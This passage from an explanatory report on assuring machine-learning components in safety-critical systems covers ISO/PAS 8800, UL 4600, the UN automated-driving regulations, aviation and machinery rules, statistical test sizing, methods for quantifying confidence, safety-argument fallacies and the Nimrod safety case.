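- dividing inputs into equivalent classes, whose members the component should handle alike
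- testing boundary values
- guessing where errors are likely, from knowledge or experience

These methods work reasonably well for the stop-sign detector because they help testers choose images without reading the code. A tester can look for errors at the 80-metre boundary in the requirement. Hawkins's verification images at the extremes of rain, fog and glare amount to boundary testing, and the deliberately difficult combinations amount to error guessing. But nobody can state how damaged a stop sign must be before it no longer counts as one, so the tester needs judgement for that case.

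### How much room the stop-sign example leaves

Hawkins's example also shows how much depends on the developer's reasons. The collection has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. One requirement the developer wrote for the data is an equal number of images of every sign in the British regulations. The collection has too few images of some wildlife warnings, so the developer merges these warnings into a single class. The developer also uses only some of the many speed-limit images.

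Merging classes balances the dataset, but the model no longer has to distinguish the merged classes. This probably does not harm stop sign detection, but it would matter if the car had to react differently to deer and ducks. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to analyse the safety effects of gaps in the data, but does not specify which classes may be merged or how many images each class needs.

The images also come from a different camera than the one on the car. Hawkins justifies this by saying that the cameras perform comparably and the images have the same resolution. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough, since cameras with the same resolution may handle darkness or glare differently. A stricter standard might have required test images from the car's own camera, which would put some burden on developers who already have a large collection from other cameras.

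The fog test has a similar gap. The detector is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 or above until the artificial haze reaches a setting of 0.5. To compare it with a driver, the developer would have to relate that setting to real visibility in metres and find out how well drivers see signs at that distance.

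### A battery estimator under two standards

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a study by researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, applies the division between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a simpler component than a camera. The component is a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

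The researchers add a monitor, an ordinary program that checks the voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to runaway overheating. An assessor can judge the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. If the monitor misses any dangerous failure, the network is still partly responsible for safety.

To find out what the network must still handle, the researchers took a table in ISO 26262 that lists measures against typical sensor faults, such as a reading that sticks at a plausible value, and assigned each measure to the monitor or the network. They could use the table to identify questions, but not to answer them for the learned part.

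The researchers then corrupted the network's inputs. The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number between 0 and 1, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. Voltage faults disturbed the estimates most, followed by current faults. Temperature faults had the least effect, even though some of them changed the input data more than the same faults in the other two readings.

Some faults had no effect for part of the battery's discharge. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a stored value of 0.6 stays the same because that bit is already 1, but a value of 0.4 becomes 1.6. For the voltage, this fault began to have an effect only when the battery had fallen to about 44% charge, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed it.

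The study used a published network trained on six discharge cycles, although the most serious hazard arises during charging. The researchers expect the results to carry over, but they have not yet evaluated the monitor. They measured how far the estimates moved but set no limit on acceptable error. The study could help an assessor divide the work between the standards, but the assessor would need much more evidence before approving the battery system.

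### UL 4600

UL 4600 centres the whole development on the safety case. Its first edition appeared in 2020 and its third in March 2023. It applies to products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless taxis and trucks, so it does not cover emergency braking in an ordinary car.

The safety case has to cover the complete product and its life, including:

- hazards, and the people in and around the vehicle
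- the operational design domain, perception and machine learning
- software, hardware and communications
- testing and the tools used in development
- maintenance, changes and what happens after an incident

For each topic, UL 4600 lists four grades of prompts, which are points for the safety case to address. Developers must address every mandatory prompt and may omit a required one only if it does not fit the product. They may omit a highly recommended prompt if they record a reason. Recommended prompts are optional.

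UL 4600 grades its prompts much as ISO 26262 grades the rows of its method tables, but those rows mostly name techniques, while many of the prompts name subjects to consider or known mistakes to avoid. The prompts help an inexperienced developer remember topics such as maintenance or emergency services, but they cannot ensure that the developer writes about them well.

UL 4600 requires the developer to define acceptable risk, argue that the product achieves it and choose metrics, called safety performance indicators, that would reveal when a claim no longer holds. It sets no tolerable crash rate, minimum test distance or pass-or-fail road test. A single number would hardly suit both a delivery robot at walking pace and a heavy truck on a motorway. For an autonomous vehicle with supplier A's detector, one indicator might be how often the radar finds a pedestrian the camera missed. The developer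 would choose the rate that triggers a warning.

An independent assessor checks whether the safety case addresses the prompts and whether its arguments and evidence are sound. A favourable assessment therefore means the developer made an adequate case for its own definition of acceptable risk. The standard is voluntary in the United States, although a contract or regulator could require it.

### The UN rules on automated driving

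On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two regulations for automated driving systems. These perform the whole driving task, including steering, accelerating and braking. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 international agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 one. Their technical content is largely parallel, but their legal effects differ.

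The main duties fall on the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global regulation, this duty includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. Such audits alone would not reveal a weak detector.

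The manufacturer must also present a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. A simulator might, for example, reproduce braking distances accurately but make pedestrians easier to recognise than they are on real roads. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

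Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after they go on sale and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The vehicles must also carry a device that records safety-related data. The authorities can then compare a manufacturer's predictions with what happened on the road.

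In March 2026, the co-chair of the drafting group, a representative of Japan, said that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The performance requirements in the draft that Sidley analysed included one that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and another that it should try to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The draft had no numerical performance limits and did not require any particular technology. Testing cannot prove that a car will never cause a collision, so an authority has to decide whether the manufacturer's argument is close enough to proof.

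UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. People can define such a driver in several ways, so this requirement does not set a single threshold. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determined and applied this level. The manufacturer could compare its system with a model driver or judge the system's behaviour in other ways, and would have to take national differences into account.

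Suppose one manufacturer's model driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another's in 1.25 seconds. At 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second), the slower driver travels another 7 metres before braking. A system that matches the slower driver could hit a pedestrian whom the faster one would have avoided, yet both manufacturers could describe their model driver as competent.

The instructions for authorities also have gaps. According to a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Governments are still working on this in a draft guidance document, which could come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

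The regulations apply whatever technology the system uses, and questions specific to learned systems are still open. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision or to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes. It would regulate the company's processes rather than require AI tests for each product, which would strengthen the UN rules' emphasis on process.

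The European Commission has looked into metrics for monitoring cars in service. A paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Such indicators could reveal problems before anyone is hurt, but a regulator would still have to decide what value is unacceptable.

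### Approval before sale, self-certification and mutual recognition

The two UN regulations exist partly because countries control vehicles in different ways. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards. American law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to present a convincing argument.

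Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and it binds only those parties to the 1958 agreement that choose to apply it. The global regulation takes effect through national rules. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating at least part of such a regulation, or give written notice of why it cannot. Countries may also adopt stricter rules.

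Sidley thought it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance instead. In July 2026 it opened a planned one-year comment period on possible chapters, including one on safety cases. Chinese officials have described a national regulation that uses the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer could therefore need different evidence for each market, even though the same global regulation influenced all three.

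The European Union already had a law for fully automated vehicles before the UN rules. The law combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer and a safety management system. It requires the documentation on the grounds that tests alone cannot cover such complex systems.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 60 parties the United Nations lists. In June, UN News gave a month for entry into force that does not fit this procedure.

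An approval under Regulation 185 is meant to be valid in the other countries that apply the regulation, so manufacturers do not have to repeat the whole procedure. It is not valid in a country that objects or decides not to apply the regulation, and it gives no automatic access to the United States. Australia is a party to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals itself.

Mutual recognition also depends on trust between authorities. Switzerland asked whether the provisions on authorities' competencies would apply to authorities receiving an approval, and the British representative replied that they applied only to those granting one. A receiving country may therefore have to accept another authority's judgement of a safety case without being able to assess the case itself. If the granting authority was too lenient, other countries could bear the consequences.

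A safety case applies to one operational design domain, and evidence from German motorways is of little use for assessing safety on crowded streets in Tokyo. In May 2026, regulators already had a review of the mutual recognition provisions on their list for the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They have also begun to consider approving an automated driving system separately from the car, which would affect how suppliers and carmakers divide responsibility.

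### Aviation, industrial equipment and machinery

Aviation has so far stayed closer to the approach of DO-178C, which sets objectives for each stage of development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and models that stop learning before they enter service.

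EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Applicants have to manage requirements and data, control and verify training, and verify the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft. Someone also has to check the data and the learning process independently. As in DO-178C, the number of objectives rises with the severity of failure. Applicants should give quantitative evidence that performance will carry over to new data, but they derive the required performance from the system's safety analysis.

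EASA's guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency is likely to expect from applicants. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal provisions for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for certifying aircraft and air traffic equipment that contains machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. DO-178C would continue to apply to the ordinary software that runs a model.

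In January 2024, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 on AI and safety functions in any industry. It classifies AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety standards fit it. Developers can assure Class I AI with existing standards. For Class II, existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify other methods to achieve the necessary safety properties. For Class III, no such methods are known. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of this framework to cars but does not use the classes.

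A technical report gives information and has no binding requirements. In 2025, ISO and IEC were therefore preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, which would include requirements, guidance and examples. Assessors could check compliance with its requirements, but a company would have to follow the specification only if a law or contract referred to it.

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. It sets general safety goals for products such as factory robots and requires manufacturers to assess the risks. Manufacturers can judge compliance themselves for most machinery, but an outside body must take part when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes too close. The wording is unclear about whether this includes a model whose parameters are fixed after training.

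Manufacturers can usually show that they have met the Regulation's goals by following harmonised European standards. Some regulators similarly combine goal-based rules with safe harbours. How useful the standards are for learned safety functions depends on whether the standards bodies can agree on suitable methods.

### A mixed shift towards goals

| Document | What it fixes | What the developer chooses | Who judges | Legal force and status |
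|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Life cycle, documents, assurance argument, some methods for deriving tests | Metrics, thresholds, data, type of model | The developer and an independent assessor | Voluntary; published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Topics of the safety case, use of indicators, independent assessment | Acceptable risk, methods, thresholds | Independent assessor | Voluntary; third edition March 2023 |
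| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audited safety management, safety case, three kinds of testing, reporting | Technology, most numerical limits, how to apply the driver benchmark | Approval authority | Binding on parties that apply it; expected in force at the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Largely the same as Regulation 185 | Largely the same as Regulation 185 | Depends on the country | Works through national rules; adopted June 2026 |
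| EASA guidance | Objectives for data, training and verification | Performance targets and means of meeting the objectives | EASA | Guidance; consultation on formal provisions opened November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development process for machine learning in aviation | Performance targets, derived from the system | Aviation regulators, if they recognise it | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Classes of AI technology and use | Methods and thresholds | No formal judge | Information only; published January 2024 |
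| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Planned requirements for AI in safety functions | Depends on the final text | An assessor, where a company adopts it | In preparation in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety goals, risk assessment, outside examination of some learned safety components | Technical means | The manufacturer or an outside body | EU law; applies from 20 January 2027 |

None of these documents sets a tolerable miss rate for a pedestrian detector, which is reasonable because a tolerable rate depends on the rest of the car. Even without such thresholds, the documents are not purely goal-based. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a life cycle for every dataset, and EASA's objectives cover each stage from collecting data to running the model. On the National Academies' grid, most of these requirements concern means, even where the document also requires a safety argument.

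This combination lets committees agree that developers should keep test data separate and explain their choice of images, even when they cannot agree on how many images are enough. However, the gap that Habli and colleagues found between a good process and a safe product remains, because a supplier could follow every step for a requirement that was too weak from the start. The duty to justify the requirement protects against this, but how well it does so depends on the person who reads the justification.

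Regulators could narrow the gap by setting a target for the whole vehicle, as the Chinese proposal does, but they would have to decide what counts as a failure and which roads the target covers. Meanwhile, two suppliers could both follow ISO/PAS 8800 even if supplier A allows 5% missed frames and supplier B allows 8%, each with a justification that its own assessor accepted.

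## How much evidence is enough

A supplier that has justified a limit on its detector's miss rate still has to show that the detector stays within it. ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and the UN rules mostly leave the developer and the assessor to decide how much evidence is enough. Statistical methods can determine how many trials a claim about a failure rate needs, but it takes judgement to decide whether the trials resemble real driving and whether the rest of the argument holds.

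### The size of a test

Suppose a supplier claims that its detector fails to notice a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters. It runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

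For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

If the detector fails once, the supplier has to find the value of p at which one failure or none would happen 5% of the time. Writing λ for the expected number of failures, n × p, the condition is approximately

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05,

which holds when λ is about 4.74. The supplier then needs about 47,000 trials for the same claim.

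| Failures in the test | λ at the 95% bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 105,000 |

The supplier has to choose the row before the test begins. If it plans for 30,000 trials and extends the test to 47,000 only after seeing a failure, a detector with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the supplier retrains the model to remove the failure, the count restarts from zero because the detector is new.

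By the same arithmetic, demonstrating the Chinese proposal's rate of one failure in 10,000 hours at this level of confidence would take 30,000 hours of driving without a failure. With 100 test cars each driving ten hours a day, that would take a month.

### Frames, pedestrians and the mix of conditions

Supplier A's 400,000 frames look like far more evidence than these tables demand. But consecutive frames of a video show the same person in the same coat against the same hedge, so a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the formula

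effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same pedestrian. If ρ is 0, every frame is a fresh trial, and if it is 1, all the frames of a pedestrian together count as a single trial. With 100 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.5, A's 400,000 frames are worth about 7,900 independent ones.

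That is still enough to support the claim that the detector misses at most 5% of frames, because with a measured rate of 2%, the upper bound would be about 2.3%. It is far too little to support a claim about people the detector never sees, because each pedestrian then counts as one trial and A has only 4,000 of them. Even if the detector found every one, A could claim only that it overlooks fewer than 3 in 4,000, or about 1 in 1,300. Pedestrians filmed on one street in one rain shower are also similar to each other, so the effective number of trials may be lower than 4,000.

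The trials must also match the conditions of real use. Suppose a test of 30,000 failure-free trials includes only 300 on wet nights, while the car will meet a tenth of its pedestrians on wet nights. The test then supports a failure-rate bound of only 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, for wet nights. A detector that failed at that rate on wet nights and never otherwise would have a 5% chance of passing the test. On the road it would fail in 10% × 1% of encounters, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the claimed limit.

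A supplier can avoid this problem by sampling test conditions in the proportions the car will meet, or by testing each condition separately and weighting the results. Either way, it needs to estimate how often each condition will occur in use, which engineers call the operational profile. A parts supplier may know much less about this than the carmaker.

### Failure-rate targets inside a safety case

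Safety standards set numerical targets for random hardware faults but not for software, which always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that such targets still make sense for learned components, because some faults will certainly remain in them and testers can estimate how often the inputs that trigger these faults occur.

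One example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without warning the car that it may be wrong must be below 0.2%, at a confidence level of 99.99%. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the component passes if it makes fewer than 149 such misses. A rate of 0.2% would produce 200 on average, but the limit is lower to allow for chance in the sampling. The calculation assumes that the images are perfectly labelled and representative of German streets. It also assumes that they are independent, which 100,000 frames from a few long videos would not be.

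The car may also leave the conditions for which its developers designed the component. It might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test all such inputs, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component fails on every one of them. If t is the upper bound from the test and o is the share of inputs from outside the intended scope, the bound on the overall failure rate is

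t × (1 − o) + o.

With o at 0.05%, the test has to show a rate of at most 0.15% instead of 0.2%, which reduces the permitted number of misses to roughly 105. This reserves a quarter of the tolerable failures for untested situations. The estimate of o comes from records of where similar cars have driven, from how often signs have changed and from expert opinion. Because o grows with time, a component that met its target at launch can exceed the target rate a few years later, even if nobody has changed the component.

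The full scheme also accounts for wrong labels and for warnings while the car is driving. Alongside the numerical target, Kläs and colleagues also want an argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise a supplier with an easy target could stop improving its component once it met the target.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, bring in evidence about robustness as well. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input from actual use wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell occurs in use and what share of its inputs the model misclassifies, and add up the products. If 70% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1% and 30% in cells with a rate of 2%, the result is

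0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%.

The cells have to be small enough that all the inputs in a cell have the same correct label. Testers can then create variations of a labelled image and know the right answer for each without asking a person. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. A camera image has millions of numbers, so a pedestrian detector has vastly more cells than anyone could sample, and the estimate would depend heavily on how the developers filled in the unsampled cells. The method is also for classifiers, whereas a detector has to locate the pedestrian too.

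### When the argument behind the number may be wrong

All these bounds hold only if their assumptions do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a simple way to include the possibility that they don't. If c is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

c × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − c) × (risk if it is wrong).

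Suppose an engineer is 99% sure of an argument that a system fails at most once in 10 million missions. If nothing is known about how the system behaves when the argument is wrong, the cautious assumption is that it always fails. The overall probability of failure is then about 1 in 100 per mission, and the 1-in-10-million figure hardly affects it.

In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) describes two ways to improve on such a pessimistic result. One is a backup claim. If the engineer can show by other means that the system fails at most once in 10,000 missions even when the main argument is wrong, the overall figure falls to about 1 in a million. Strigini notes that regulators like to see such material, although it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

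Experience can also lower the cautious figure. A system that always failed would fail on its first mission, so every safe mission rules out some of the worst possibilities. In the example without a backup claim, 1,000 safe missions bring the figure down from 1 in 100 to about 4 in a million. Carmakers could use this reasoning to release a detector gradually, starting with a small fleet. The reasoning assumes that the early missions resemble the later ones and that nobody retrains the model in between.

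### Grading evidence

Much of the evidence in a safety case, such as a review of the labelling instructions, doesn't produce a failure rate. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, suggest judging evidence by how directly it addresses the claim (relevance), how much of the claim it addresses (coverage), and how far several pieces of evidence rest on different approaches (independence).

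Supplier A's test report is highly relevant to the claim about its miss rate but covers only daytime. A second daytime test would add little because it would cover the same part of the claim. Evidence from a different source, such as records from cars already on the road, would add more than another 100,000 frames from the same streets.

Weaver also proposed grading confidence in each claim on a scale, for example from 1 to 4. Tables show which combinations of grades support a claim at a higher level. For instance, two quite different pieces of support at level 3 can together justify level 4. Graydon notes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that Weaver offered no evidence that the tables are sound and described them as only one possible approach.

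Graydon compares this scale with other ways of expressing confidence and finds none that suits every purpose. One is to count the reasons for doubt that the developers have eliminated, as in "3 of 4". The count can be high even when the claim is probably false, because it leaves out doubts that nobody thought of. Another is to ask experts for probabilities, but their answers can differ widely. In one exercise, 12 experts estimated how likely an example system was to fail, discussed their answers and revised them. Three still gave it a very high failure rate, and the other nine experts' averages ranged over two or three orders of magnitude.

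### Calculating confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. Many use Bayesian networks, in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims below it. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that A's labels are good. The reviewer would be 95% sure of the miss rate if they are and 40% sure if they are not. Confidence in the miss rate is then

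0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84.

The program repeats this step for every claim up to the top of the argument.

Belief functions, which come from Dempster–Shafer theory, let the reviewer leave part of the judgement open. Someone who has seen only a few of A's labels might give 0.6 to "the labels are good" and 0.1 to "the labels are bad", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The belief that the labels are good is then 0.6, and its plausibility is 0.9 because the uncommitted 0.3 might turn out to support it. Herd and Heinemann's division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty is a version of the same idea.

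In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA memorandum, 2016; journal article, 2017), Graydon and Holloway tested whether calculations of confidence in assurance arguments can be trusted. They collected 12 techniques from 15 papers, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the published example and then varied it, keeping the original weights and formulas so that misuse could not explain any odd results.

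They found an implausible result for nine of the twelve papers. Two of the other three contained no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example in the third was not suited to variation. The table shows four of the results. The first two come from a technique based on belief functions and the others from two techniques based on Bayesian networks.

| Change to the example | What one would expect | What the calculation gave |
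|---|---|---|
| The evidence on one of 21 hazards turns out strongly negative | A sharp drop in confidence | The top claim's score fell from 0.801 to 0.765 |
| Analysts then count 19 of the other hazards as one, with the same system and evidence | Little change | The score fell from 0.765 to 0.079 |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | A collapse of confidence | Confidence in safety fell from 90.0% to 86.4% |
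| A system's risk rises at least 100,000-fold | A much worse result | The same result |

For a pedestrian detector, the first row would mean that good evidence about twenty ordinary situations could hide strong evidence that the detector fails in a twenty-first. A more absurd example involved a questionnaire about how far to trust a hazard log, a project's list of known hazards. Two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could earn the log a very high score, because the questions ask whether the checker was independent and whether information about the staff's competence exists.

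Most of the papers supported their technique with one example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway found only two studies that involved other people. In one, 31 master's students assessed steps of arguments. Their judgements differed from the calculated ones by about as much as each student's judgements varied when repeated, roughly 0.6 to 1.1 steps on a five-step scale. But the researchers had used the same answers to tune the technique. In the other, 21 safety experts gave their opinion of a technique after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but this is evidence more about the presentation than about the technique.

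A counterexample proves that a technique can go wrong, but not that it usually does. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still beat unaided judgement on average, but say its proponents would have to show this with experiments or historical data. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

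### A reply, and the cost in hours

Bloomfield and Rushby think most of the implausible results arise because the techniques try to do too much at once. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, and calculate confidence only after dealing with the defeaters. In the example with 21 hazards, the claim about the badly supported hazard would fail the first check, so reviewers would not go on to calculate confidence.

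Bloomfield and Rushby also changed how they calculate confidence. Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so ten claims at 95% each gave a parent claim only about 60%. They now use different formulas for different kinds of argument. When the supporting claims divide the problem into separate parts, the parent's confidence is the weighted average of theirs. They concede that an average is not very sensitive to a single weak claim, which is why the earlier check matters.

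Graydon and Holloway's objection about counting hazards is harder to dismiss. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger claim into ten at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That is true if the reviewer remembers to reduce the figures, but a supplier who splits a claim to improve its score has no reason to point this out. The reply also leaves the hardest task, deciding whether the argument is sound, to human judgement, and the method has no experimental support of its own yet.

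Another objection to quantitative confidence assessment is the effort it takes. A survey found that practitioners regard the extra work as a key barrier, and Graydon and Holloway doubted that some techniques would scale to arguments of realistic size. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate the work by modelling an argument as a regular tree, with its size taken from six published cases that averaged 370 elements. They count the decisions a user has to make, assuming that software fills in sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

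| Method, for an argument of about 350 elements | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Belief functions | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Certus is Diemert and Weber's method, in which users describe their confidence in words such as "high" or "skeptical". In its worst case, the user writes a separate rule for every combination of nine confidence levels, which hardly anyone would do.

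The estimated hours rest on intuition, as Diemert and Weber acknowledge. They allow five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each setting in the argument. The method with belief functions takes longest mainly because it requires two judgements about each piece of evidence, and the model allows five minutes for each. If the second took only a few seconds, most of the difference would disappear. But even 26 hours is little work compared with a test of 400,000 labelled frames. If the estimates are roughly right, the main obstacle to using these methods is that nobody knows whether the resulting number is meaningful.

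### Arguments that look complete

A safety case can contain every expected element and still rest on bad reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for such reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked whatever seemed faulty and agreed on a joint list.

The first case was for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. In nine pages of diagrams they found 29 fallacies, most of them reasons that did not support the claim above them. For example, the case claimed that there was enough evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements said only that somebody had specified various parts of the training.

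The second case, for managing European airspace, had 14 fallacies in two pages. Its argument, that the airspace is safe because each region is safe, did not cover handovers of aircraft between controllers in different regions. The third, for a store of radioactive waste in Swiss clay, had only two fallacies, and both reviewers found it the most convincing. Both airspace cases were preliminary, and Greenwell and colleagues assessed the reasoning, not the safety of the systems.

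They compiled a catalogue of 33 fallacies in eight groups, and several of them fit learned components closely:

- Unrepresentative sample: supplier A tests only by day and claims a miss rate for day and night.
- Insufficient sample size: a supplier counts frames where it should count pedestrians.
- Pseudo-precision: a report gives a miss rate of 2.037% although the labels may be wrong in several percent of frames.
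- Arguing from ignorance: a supplier concludes that no dangerous situations remain because it has found no more, without saying how hard it looked.
- Fallacious composition: a carmaker argues that the car is safe because the camera, the detector and the brakes are each safe.

None of these would leave a gap in the diagram, because every claim would have evidence below it. A reader needs some knowledge of the subject to see that it is the wrong evidence.

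### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, a report commissioned by the British government.

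The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to the passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the operational profile had changed in that time. The fleet was ageing and flying more, and it had gained an air-to-air refuelling system, which XV230 had just used when the fire broke out. The long record without such a fire was therefore weaker evidence for the safety of flights in 2006 than it appeared.

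The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The actual safety case did list hazards, but *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40% of the risks were not properly resolved, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft were not involved in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

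Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as long, obscure and written to comply with a rule. Audits checked how they were written, not their content. Inquiries after the Ladbroke Grove train crash, several years before the Nimrod was lost, had heard much the same about railway safety cases. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but wants to call them "risk cases" so that authors try to find and control risks instead of assuming at the outset that the system is safe.

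### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the approach more fundamentally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to overlook what contradicts it (confirmation bias), so someone asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes*, Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias and that no regulator can be an expert on every kind of argument a company might submit. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience, and argues in another message that a required process leaves no room to choose what to tell the regulator.

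That last point is too strong for learned components, because a supplier that must test against the requirements still chooses the test images. A rule that also fixed the images would remove this choice, but every supplier could then train for the test.

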